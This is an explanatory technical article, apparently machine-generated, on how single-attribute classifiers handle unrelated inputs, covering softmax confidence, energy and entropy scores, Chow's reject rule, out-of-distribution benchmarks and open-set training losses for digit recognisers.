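# Abstention and false flags when a single-attribute classifier meets unrelated inputs

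## What a single-attribute classifier reports about an unrelated input

A single-attribute classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes according to one property. A sentiment classifier, for instance, sorts texts by whether they express a favourable or unfavourable opinion. Developers train such a program on examples that people have labelled, and normally every example has the property in one form or the other. In use, the program also receives inputs to which the property doesn't apply. A bus timetable expresses no opinion, but a sentiment classifier has only two classes, so it may well return "positive, 95%" for the timetable.

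A classifier's *attribute axis* is the property whose values it separates. Inputs are *on-axis* if the property applies to them, and *off-axis* if it does not or if they belong to none of the trained classes. Most classifiers rely on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers usually call inputs that violate this assumption "out-of-distribution", a wider term than "off-axis". A restaurant review is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews, but it still expresses an opinion, so a good classifier should label it. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, make the same distinction for images. They call a sketch of a familiar object a non-semantic shift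 and an object from an unseen class a semantic shift, and only the semantic shift takes an input off-axis.

### From raw scores to a percentage

The classifier first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. Say that the timetable gets 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

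With logits of 2 and −1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(−1) about 0.37, so "positive" gets 7.39/7.76, or 95%. Logits of 12 and 9 give the same answer because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, and adding ten to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The *energy score*, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, also reflects their overall size. It is 2.05 for the first pair and 12.05 for the second. An off-axis input will not necessarily have the lower energy score.

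*Softmax confidence* is the largest of the probabilities, here 0.95. *Entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is 1 bit for an even split between two classes, 0 for certainty, and about 0.28 bits for the timetable.

With two classes, confidence and entropy are interchangeable as abstention scores. If m is the larger probability, the entropy is −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m). Its slope, log₂((1 − m)/m), is negative for every m above 0.5, so entropy falls as confidence rises. A rule that abstains below 90% confidence therefore picks out the same inputs as one that abstains above about 0.47 bits. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove more generally that two scores separate on-axis from off-axis inputs equally well on all possible data exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. (For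 entropy, the score is its negative.) The equivalence between confidence and entropy fails with three classes. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have higher confidence than 0.50, 0.50 and 0, but they also have higher entropy, 1.44 bits against 1.

An operator can let a classifier decline some inputs by setting an *abstention threshold*, for example 0.9, and accepting a label only when the confidence is above it. The timetable, with a confidence of 0.95, passes this threshold and becomes a *confident misclassification*. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get a label, so it is 80% if 800 of 1,000 inputs clear the threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a stricter threshold tends to make the remaining labels more accurate but leave more inputs unlabelled.

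Many classifiers run as a *screen* on a stream of inputs to pick out the few that need action. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages contain a complaint, and a screen flags 80 of these along with 99 of the other 9,900. Its *false-flag rate* is 99/9,900, or 1%. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 80/179, or 45%, because complaints are rare.

Another measure, *AUROC*, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen on-axis input scores higher than a randomly chosen off-axis one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5 on average. If two reviews score 0.99 and 0.90 and two timetables score 0.95 and 0.60, the review scores higher in three of the four pairings and the AUROC is 0.75.

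### Two ways to arrive at 50/50

"I loved every minute" is on-axis and clearly positive. "Superb acting, hopeless plot" is also on-axis, but it is ambiguous, and sensible readers would disagree about its label. The bus timetable is off-axis. There are grounds to abstain on both the mixed review and the timetable, but for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first case *ambiguity rejection* and the second *novelty rejection*. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, traces the distinction to Dubuisson and Masson, who in 1993 added a "distance reject" for patterns far from every training example to the older reject for patterns that fall between two classes.

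If the classifier returns 50% for a text, the operator cannot tell whether the text is a mixed review or a timetable. The two probabilities must add up to one, so they show only the balance between positive and negative, which can be even because the evidence in the text conflicts or because there is none. More training data of the same kind does not help. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a model that learns only how labels depend on texts does not learn which texts are common and which are unusual.

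*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in practice, using classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper compared familiar pictures to which several labels applied with pictures of things outside the trained classes. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

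Off-axis inputs can score far from 50%. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain that when a classifier divides two classes by a plane, its confidence grows with distance from the plane. A classifier of bicycles and airplanes can therefore confidently label an unrelated object "airplane" because it lies far out on that side. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, a car-truck classifier confidently labels a dog a truck because the dog shares some feature that separates trucks from cars. The timetable's 95% could come from a word like "express" that happens to appear more often in favourable reviews.

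### The factor that the classifier leaves out

A text can only be positive if it expresses an opinion in the first place. The probability that a text x is positive therefore splits into two factors:

P(positive given x) = P(on-axis given x) × P(positive given x and on-axis)

Training on labelled reviews gives the classifier an estimate of only the second factor, the probability that a text is positive if it expresses an opinion. Suppose the timetable has a 0.02 chance of expressing any opinion. Then the probability that it is positive is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, the probability that it is negative is 0.001, and the probability that it is neither is 0.98. The classifier's 95% may be a correct estimate of how the text would lean if it were an opinion, but it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the timetable is favourable.

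Hsu and colleagues explain overconfidence as the result of dividing one small probability by another. For an unfamiliar image, the probability that it is familiar and belongs to the leading class might be 0.09, and the probability that it is familiar at all might be 0.1. An ordinary classifier in effect outputs the first divided by the second, which is 0.9.

The missing factor, the probability that x is on-axis, depends on the stream as well as on the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is on-axis equal the odds for a random text from that stream, multiplied by how many times more likely a text like x is among on-axis texts than among off-axis texts. If half the texts in a stream are reviews and x has a 0.02 probability of being on-axis, its odds are 1 to 49. In a stream where one text in ten is a review, the odds for the same text drop to 1 to 441, a probability of about 0.002, but the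 classifier returns 95% in both streams.

A confidence threshold can be useless when the classifier's score leaves out the probability that a text belongs to any of the classes. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) construct such a case in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. In a two-class version of it, one text has probabilities of 0.49 positive, 0.49 negative and 0.02 neither, and another has 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. An ordinary classifier reports 50/50 for both, so every threshold accepts both or declines both.

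They also prove that where the off-axis inputs form a single unseen class, the best rule abstains when the reported confidence is *above* a certain level, which varies from input to input. The usual rule abstains when confidence is low. The difference arises because the division makes reported confidence larger than the full probability by a factor of 1/P(on-axis given x), which is 50 for the timetable, and a large factor marks an off-axis input. The result doesn't justify treating high confidence as a warning sign in practice, because calculating the level requires the full probability, which the classifier lacks.

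### When to abstain and when to flag

The standard rule for abstaining goes back to C.-K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label nothing, and an abstention c. Assigning a class costs, on average, the probability that the class is wrong. The cheapest label is therefore the most probable one, at an expected cost of 1 − m, where m is the top probability. Abstaining is cheaper if c is smaller than that, which gives Chow's rule:

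abstain when m < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two classes. Let c be the penalty for abstaining, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the classifier never abstains, because its top probability is always at least 0.5.

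The derivation treats 1 − m as the probability of an error, which is correct only if the input belongs to one of the trained classes. As Dalitz notes, Chow assumed that all classes are known in advance. With c = 0.2, the rule labels the timetable "positive" because it scores 0.95. Once the calculation includes the chance that the input belongs to no trained class, the probability that this label is correct is only 0.019. Its expected loss is therefore 1 − 0.019 = 0.981, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Lowering c does not fix the rule, because a threshold strict enough to reject the timetable also rejects every genuine review that scores 0.95.

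The same assumption affects the estimate of how often the system errs. Chow showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from the rates of abstention at different thresholds, without checking any labels. If a stream consists only of timetables that all score 0.95, this calculation predicts an error rate of 5%, although all the labels are wrong.

Chow's cost argument still holds if the classifier abstains when P(on-axis given x) × m is below 1 − c. Equivalently, it abstains when its own risk of error, 1 − m, plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio is too high. The likelihood ratio is how much more often off-axis inputs look like x than on-axis inputs do. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of this form, with Chow's rule as the special case that gives the likelihood ratio no weight. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, start instead from a requirement to keep a minimum share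 of the on-axis inputs and reach the same form.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives that the top probability is the best guide to misclassified on-axis inputs and the density ratio is the best guide to off-axis ones, so neither can replace the other. It also warns that training a model to separate on-axis from off-axis inputs can reduce the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers to on-axis inputs.

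Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot learn the complete rule from reviews alone. No algorithm that sees only on-axis data can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible kind of off-axis input. The same collection of reviews could be followed by a stream of timetables or a stream of recipes, and the best rule for one may not suit the other. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold whatever the data look like, so it does not rule out methods that assume something about the off-axis inputs or sample them. Franc and colleagues propose a method that uses an unlabelled mixture, which an operator can collect by recording what a deployed classifier receives.

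A screen either flags an input or doesn't, and its two possible errors are usually not equally serious. Let a false flag have a loss of α and a miss a loss of 1 − α, and let p be the probability that the input has the property sought. The expected loss is α(1 − p) from flagging and (1 − α)p from not flagging, so flagging is better when p is above α. This threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as serious as a false flag, and 90% if the reverse is true. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that Chow's two-class rule amounts to two such decisions, one with its threshold at c and the other at 1 − c.

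Here too, p has to be the full probability. A screen for favourable texts should not flag the timetable at either threshold, because its full probability of 0.019 is below both. If the operator uses the classifier's 0.95 instead, the screen flags the timetable even when a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss.

### What the output should be

Researchers and developers disagree about the right output for an off-axis input, partly because they want to use the output for different purposes. The table compares four specifications on the timetable and the mixed review, assuming that the review is on-axis with probability 0.98 and evenly balanced.

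| Specification | Bus timetable | Mixed review |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.51 positive, 0.49 negative | 0.50 positive, 0.50 negative |
| An explicit "none of these" | 0.019 positive, 0.001 negative, 0.98 none | 0.49 positive, 0.49 negative, 0.02 none |
| A relevance check first | stopped before classification | passed on, then 0.50 positive, 0.50 negative |
| A screen for favourable texts | no flag at a threshold of 0.1 | flag at a threshold of 0.1 |

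The appeal of *equal probabilities* is that the output favours neither class when the input offers no evidence either way. Developers can train for it by adding off-axis examples with an even split as the target, a technique known as outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what an ideally trained classifier would then output. For K classes, the probability of a class is P(on-axis given x) times its ordinary probability, plus (1 − P(on-axis given x))/K. For the timetable that makes 0.019 + 0.49, or about 0.51. A confidence threshold now stops the timetable, but the output is almost the same as for the mixed review, so the operator still cannot tell the two apart. A screen with a threshold of 0.1 would wrongly flag the timetable and every other text that is plainly off-axis. Li and colleagues also found that an image classifier trained this way lost more than 10% in accuracy on altered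 pictures of the classes it was supposed to recognise.

An explicit "none of these" class keeps the two cases apart and puts the full probabilities in the output. Dalitz objected to it on principle because nobody knows the distribution of the unknown class, so it can't be estimated from training data like those of the other classes. How well this approach works depends on whether the off-axis examples used in training resemble the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "none". It rejected bottles and cans well but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the trained classes. The experiment was small, but it supports Dalitz's worry about a badly chosen sample. A developer who knows what inputs to expect can choose much more representative examples.

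A *separate relevance check* decides whether the input is on-axis before the classifier runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a check works with any classifier, including one already in service, saves computation, and makes clear why an input received no label. But a check that shares no information with the classifier cannot use the classifier's uncertainty. Two thresholds in a row can also pass an input that a single threshold on the combined probability would reject. For example, a text with a 0.6 chance of being on-axis and, if so, a 0.6 chance of being positive clears two thresholds of 0.5, although its overall probability of being positive is only 0.36. Many such checks also measure familiarity, so they would wrongly reject the restaurant review.

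The choice among these three seems to matter less for detection than one might expect. The different methods performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way on the same off-axis images. But the number each method outputs has a different meaning, which affects what an operator can safely do with it.

The simplest specification for a screen is to return *no flag* for unrelated inputs. The operator only needs to find the texts that have the property, so the timetable can share an output with the unfavourable review. This also avoids the extra reading that abstention can create, since systems that abstain often pass the input to a person, who then has to read most of the stream if most of it is unrelated to the attribute. For some attributes, "no flag" is right by definition. A timetable that nobody sent as spam is "not spam", as long as the developers meant that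 class to cover everything else and trained it accordingly. With opposites such as favourable and unfavourable, the shared output loses information. A shop that used the unflagged share of its messages to measure discontent would count timetables as complaints.

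## Softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs: the 2017 baseline experiments and what followed

The easiest abstention rule to try is a threshold on softmax confidence, because most classifiers already compute it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well softmax confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2017, and researchers still compare new scores against its method. Its classifiers were small and its numbers are dated, but later work keeps finding the same pattern. Confidence on unrelated inputs is often far too high, but usually lower than on familiar ones.

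### The baseline experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained each classifier on one dataset and recorded its confidence on test examples from the same dataset. They then ran it on a different dataset, or on random noise, and calculated the AUROC for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones by confidence. The table gives some of the results. Its third column shows whether the unfamiliar inputs were off-axis, a distinction the experiments did not make.

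| Classifier | Unfamiliar inputs | Off-axis? | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | Yes | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface letters | Yes | 92% | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Black-and-white photographs | Yes | 87% | 0.95 |
| News stories, 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | Yes | 47% | 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | Posts on 5 other subjects | Yes | 65% | 0.75 |
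| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | No | 62% | 0.95 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | Words in weblogs | No | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit classifier had ten classes, so an even spread of probability would have given noise a confidence of 10%. Its average confidence on noise was 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the real digits it misread. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high confidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. For example, one logit of 4.5 and nine of 0 give a top probability of 91%.

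The same confidence still ranked a digit above noise nine times out of ten. This ranking rate is the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that most digits score above 0.99 and most noise images score between 0.85 and 0.98. A noise image has no correct label, so a score of 0.91 can't be read as a 91% chance that its label is correct, but a threshold of 0.985 would still separate the two groups well. A threshold of 0.9 would let much of the noise through, even though it sounds strict. It is better to set the threshold so that, say, 95% of real digits score above it. This requires only digits, but the operator still needs a sample of unrelated inputs to find out how many of them also score above the threshold.

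Product reviews still express opinions, so the AUROC of 0.95 for them isn't evidence that confidence can pick out unrelated text. The test changed the domain but kept the same attribute, so a good sentiment classifier should label these texts, and a threshold that rejects them may throw away correct answers. Mean confidence on the product reviews was only 62%, lower than the 74% on film reviews that the classifier got wrong. Neither figure shows how the classifier would handle unrelated text such as a bus timetable.

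The part-of-speech tagger's AUROC of 0.61 on weblogs looks bad only if the aim is to reject them. The tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and words in weblogs have parts of speech just as words in newswire do. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, so the tagger's 93% confidence may have been justified.

The tests with held-out subjects are better evidence about off-axis text, because no trained class fits a text on a subject the classifier never learned. In these tests, the AUROC was 0.95 for one collection and 0.75 for the other. Both classifiers were simple networks that sorted texts by subject, so how well the score works depends on more than the method and the type of task.

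### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that some overconfidence is unavoidable in a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

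The proof multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens in proportion to the scaling, so the softmax probability of that logit's class approaches 100%.

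If a two-class network has a single input x and its logits differ by 0.5x for positive x, its confidence at x = 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. At x = 10 the difference is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, although the larger input may resemble nothing in the training data. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, only shifts the high confidence to larger inputs. With a constant of 10, the confidence is 62% at x = 10 but 99.3% at x = 100.

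The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The result holds in almost every direction from the origin, with exceptions where the logits of two classes tie for the fastest growth. It describes only the limit, so confidence may fall for a while as the input moves outward. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each training example's contribution to the logits fades with distance, so the logits even out far from all the data and the classes get almost equal probabilities.

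The theorem's most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much protection this gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images. The scaled images mostly fell outside the valid range, but when the researchers clipped the values to between 0 and 1, confidence stayed above 95% for over 98% of the images. Bounded inputs can therefore also receive very high confidence, at least if someone constructs them for that purpose.

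Overconfidence was milder on inputs that were not constructed this way. The digit classifier in this study averaged only 46% confidence on smoothed noise and 49% on grey photographs, with AUROCs above 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 91% for noise is therefore specific to one network and one kind of noise. Hein and colleagues used a different architecture and penalised large weights in training, which by itself reduces overconfidence. Their network had more trouble with handwritten letters, averaging 82% confidence with an AUROC of 0.88, and more than a third of the letters exceeded a confidence threshold that 95% of digits exceeded. In ordinary use, off-axis inputs that share strokes and shapes with the trained classes seem to be a greater danger than inputs that don't resemble those classes.

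The theorem applies even less directly to newer architectures, many of which include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. Comparable networks without it can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments. The proof concerns networks that predict a number, and bounding a classifier's output may not usefully limit its confidence. If its logit difference could never exceed 10, its confidence could still reach 99.995%.

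### Counting confident errors

Mean confidence is a poor guide to which inputs will pass a confidence threshold. A classifier that averages 60% on unrelated inputs might assign about 60% to nearly all of them, or it might assign 99.9% to a few. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) therefore measured E99, the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence. E99 should be below 1% for a well-calibrated classifier, whose confidence matches its accuracy.

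Researchers trained a network to recognise gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on people inside and outside that range. Its overall error rate was 2.8% for familiar ages and 14.7% for unfamiliar ones. Predictions made with 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for unfamiliar ages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.3 percentage points for familiar ages and 10.9 for unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling, with the constant fitted on familiar faces, reduced these gaps to 0.4 and 8.7 points.

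The unfamiliar faces were on-axis, because the gender labels also applied to children and pensioners. Li and Hoiem deliberately left out images to which no label applied, such as a pizza shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. E99 would be useless for those images. Either label is wrong for a pizza, so the error rate among confident predictions is 100% whether one pizza in a thousand clears the threshold or all of them do. The useful measure for off-axis inputs is the rate of confident misclassification among all of them. If 2 of 1,000 pizzas score above 99%, that rate is 0.2%.

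Temperature scaling also affects the two counts differently. It can reduce the number of inputs that exceed a fixed 99% threshold. But with two classes, it doesn't change the order of the inputs by confidence, because it divides every logit difference by the same constant. If the operator then lowers the threshold so that as many on-axis inputs pass as before, exactly the same off-axis inputs pass too.

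### What the energy score adds

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy score, which keeps that size, to recognise unfamiliar inputs. (Physicists' convention gives energy the opposite sign, so in the paper a familiar input has low energy.) The score has a simple relation to softmax confidence:

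log(softmax confidence) = largest logit − energy score

For the timetable with logits of 2 and −1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence is 2 − 2.05 = −0.05, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a higher energy score, and that subtracting the energy score from the top logit cancels much of this difference. In one of their examples, a photograph from a familiar collection and a picture of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

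The paper tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against six collections of other images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, softmax confidence accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar ones, and the energy score accepted 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, so it can hide a substantial change at the threshold an operator uses. But the energy score had a slightly lower AUROC than confidence on pictures of textures and of house numbers.

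A filter can also be unusable despite an AUROC above 0.9. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are on-axis and the same rates apply. Softmax confidence accepts 95 of the 100 and about 5,050 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 2% of the accepted inputs are on-axis. With the energy score, just under 3% are. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other.

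The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit for one input changes its energy score by 5 but leaves its loss unchanged. Training therefore does not determine the level that the score measures. This is a theoretical reason for caution about the argument of Liu and colleagues, who link the energy score to how common an input is in the training data and argue that training raises the score of familiar examples. Whether familiar inputs end up with higher scores has to be tested by experiment.

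With a two-class classifier, the energy score can add information beyond confidence only if the classifier has learned an overall logit level as well as the difference between the logits. Many two-class classifiers output a single number z, which is above zero for "positive" and below zero for "negative". Treating z as the pair of logits z and 0 gives an energy score that rises steadily with z, so a clearly unfavourable review would score lower than an unrelated text with z near zero. Splitting z into the logits z/2 and −z/2 gives an energy score that ranks inputs exactly as confidence does.

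Studies of text classifiers disagree about whether energy scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence does. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) examined a classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants done. Its softmax scores were concentrated at high values for both known and unknown types of request, and energy scores separated the two better. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify research abstracts into 132 subject areas, then tested them on abstracts from those areas and 44 others. On a measure of accuracy at a threshold tuned with both known and unknown examples, softmax confidence scored 0.32 for both models and energy only 0.17. The largest logit alone did about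 as well as softmax confidence.

None of these scores was good. In a preliminary test with only 8 categories, Yang and colleagues reached 0.75, and they suspect that the models were more to blame than the choice of score. If they are right, replacing a poor classifier's confidence with a more sophisticated function of the same logits may not help much.

### Entropy and distance

Entropy, the other standard score, ranks inputs the same way as confidence when there are two classes, and seldom ranks them differently in experiments with more. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure of how far the probabilities lie from an even split, which is equivalent to entropy for ranking, and its results closely tracked those of confidence.

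*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared scores by how well they separated a network's errors from its correct answers. The network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. Confidence and entropy had a rank correlation of 1.000 to three decimal places. Their AUROCs were 0.9230 and 0.9233, a difference that could easily be chance, so an operator should expect no practical benefit from replacing one with the other.

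Gogulapati also tested a score based on an image's *features*, the list of numbers a network uses to represent the image before computing the logits. The score measured how far these features lay from the average features of the predicted class. This distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining it with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, which was lower than without the distance. Adding the distance did the most harm among the predictions ranked safest. The network had mislabelled 8 of the 5,000 images that entropy ranked safest, compared with 34 of the 5,000 ranked safest by all three scores combined.

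The study used one training run and a deliberately simple distance, and Gogulapati does not claim that better distances would also fail. All the test images belonged to the ten trained classes, so the results are evidence only about errors for on-axis inputs. They do not show whether distance helps with off-axis inputs, which researchers mostly developed distance scores to handle.

### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

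Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score can reliably identify inputs from outside the trained classes, and that better formulas will not help. Confidence, entropy and energy measure how strongly an input supports one trained label over another, and distance measures how unusual its features are. None of these is the probability that the input comes from outside the trained classes. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may not learn the features that would distinguish them from everything else.

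Both kinds of score failed in this way in the experiments. In the car-truck classifier that labels dogs as trucks, confidence on dogs overlapped completely with confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate them. Distance failed in a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, where dogs had almost the same features as cats and the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. The problem also affected large classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 models, trained to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes, on three collections of unfamiliar pictures. At a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images, softmax confidence let through an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

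One problem with the distance score is that the useful information is present but hard to find. When the researchers chose features by looking at the unfamiliar pictures, the score's AUROC improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection worked poorly for others. This fits Franc and colleagues' proof that no method can learn the best rule for every kind of off-axis input from on-axis data alone.

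Two popular remedies have the same difficulty because neither directly measures whether an input is unfamiliar. One is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as developers collect more familiar examples, even though unrelated inputs remain just as unrelated. The other is to model how common each input is and reject the rare ones. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2 with the same spread. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −2 and 2 are equally rare, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar.

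The argument is a convincing case against guarantees but a weaker prediction about any particular classifier, because the answer to one question can be a good clue to another. An input unrelated to every class often lacks features that support any of them, so its logits are close together. Confidence separated digits from grey photographs almost perfectly in Hein and colleagues' experiments, and known from unknown news subjects with an AUROC of 0.95 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that simple confidence remains highly competitive on standard tests.

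Larger models trained on more varied data also do better, presumably because they learn features that their final task does not require. Softmax confidence missed 71% to 83% of the unfamiliar pictures with a small ImageNet classifier, depending on the collection, and 45% to 56% with the largest model in the comparison. In a wider comparison of 54 models, some of the best had also been trained on a larger collection that included one of the unfamiliar sets, so their results overstate how well they would handle new inputs.

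One result that Li and colleagues report as a failure is arguably correct behavior. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs written about image captions. Softmax confidence accepted 96% of these, about the same share as for familiar pairs. But the three labels also apply to caption sentences, so the pairs are on-axis and the classifier should accept them. A second test paired questions with sentences from Wikipedia, where the relation at issue is whether the sentence answers the question. These pairs are much closer to off-axis, and softmax confidence accepted 83% to 88% of them, which does support the argument.

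Li and colleagues consider an explicit "none of these" class the most natural solution, but training one requires a representative sample of off-axis inputs. Testing a confidence threshold requires a similar sample. The AUROCs for off-axis inputs in these studies range from 0.54 to above 0.99, and neither the classifier's accuracy nor its confidence on familiar data shows where in that range a new stream will fall.

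## Teaching a classifier to reject: digit recognisers shown letters from other scripts

If confidence scores alone don't identify off-axis inputs, a developer can train the classifier on examples of what it should reject. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared several ways of training with such *background examples*. A developer can collect only a few kinds of background example, but unlimited kinds of off-axis input may arrive in use. The training is therefore useful mainly if it also helps the classifier reject kinds of input it wasn't shown.

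### Four digit recognisers

The main experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained one network on digits alone and three others on digits plus handwritten Latin letters as background examples. They then tested all four on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, which were not in the training data.

The three networks that saw letters were each trained to handle them differently. The first had an eleventh output, a *background class*, and learned to assign every letter to it. The second had only the ten digit outputs and used a new training loss, the *entropic open-set loss*, to learn to give each digit a probability of 10% when it saw a letter. The third used the *Objectosphere loss*, which has the same target and also trains the network to respond weakly to letters and strongly to digits.

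A background class extends an idea that Dhamija and colleagues trace to Matan and colleagues, who in 1990 added a constant to the denominator of softmax. With a constant of 20, logits of 2 and −1 give the leading class a probability of 7.39/27.76, or 27%, where ordinary softmax gives 95%. Logits of 12 and 9 still give 95%, because the constant is tiny compared with their exponentials. A background class replaces the constant with an extra logit that the network computes for each input.

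To compare the networks, the researchers drew an *open-set classification rate curve*, in which each point represents one confidence threshold. The point's height is the share of digits that the network labels correctly with a confidence above the threshold. Its horizontal position is the share of off-axis characters that get any digit label, which the paper calls the false positive rate. For example, if a network correctly labels 950 of 1,000 digits and accepts 100 of 10,000 letters at a threshold of 0.9, the point lies at 1% across and 95% up. Lowering the threshold moves the point to the right and usually upward, until the network accepts everything and the height equals its ordinary accuracy.

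Unlike AUROC, the curve takes into account whether the network classifies digits correctly. A 7 that the network confidently reads as a 1 counts as a success for AUROC if it scores higher than the letters, but it doesn't raise the curve. Rescaling the scores without changing their order, for example by squaring every confidence, leaves the curve unchanged, although it changes a plot of accuracy against threshold.

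The table gives the share of digits that each network labelled correctly at four false positive rates on Devanagari.

| Training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only, ordinary softmax | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Letters as a background class | 0% | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| Letters with the entropic open-set loss | 71.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Letters with the Objectosphere loss | 73.5% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

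The four networks perform similarly at a false positive rate of 10%, but a stream of mostly unrelated inputs needs a much lower rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 characters are digits and the rest are Devanagari. At a rate of 1%, 99 Devanagari characters get a digit label. The ordinary network correctly labels only 8 digits, while the Objectosphere network correctly labels 97, so about half of the characters that even the better network accepts are wrong. At 0.1%, the Objectosphere network accepts about ten Devanagari characters and correctly labels 91 digits, so about 90% of its accepted characters are right.

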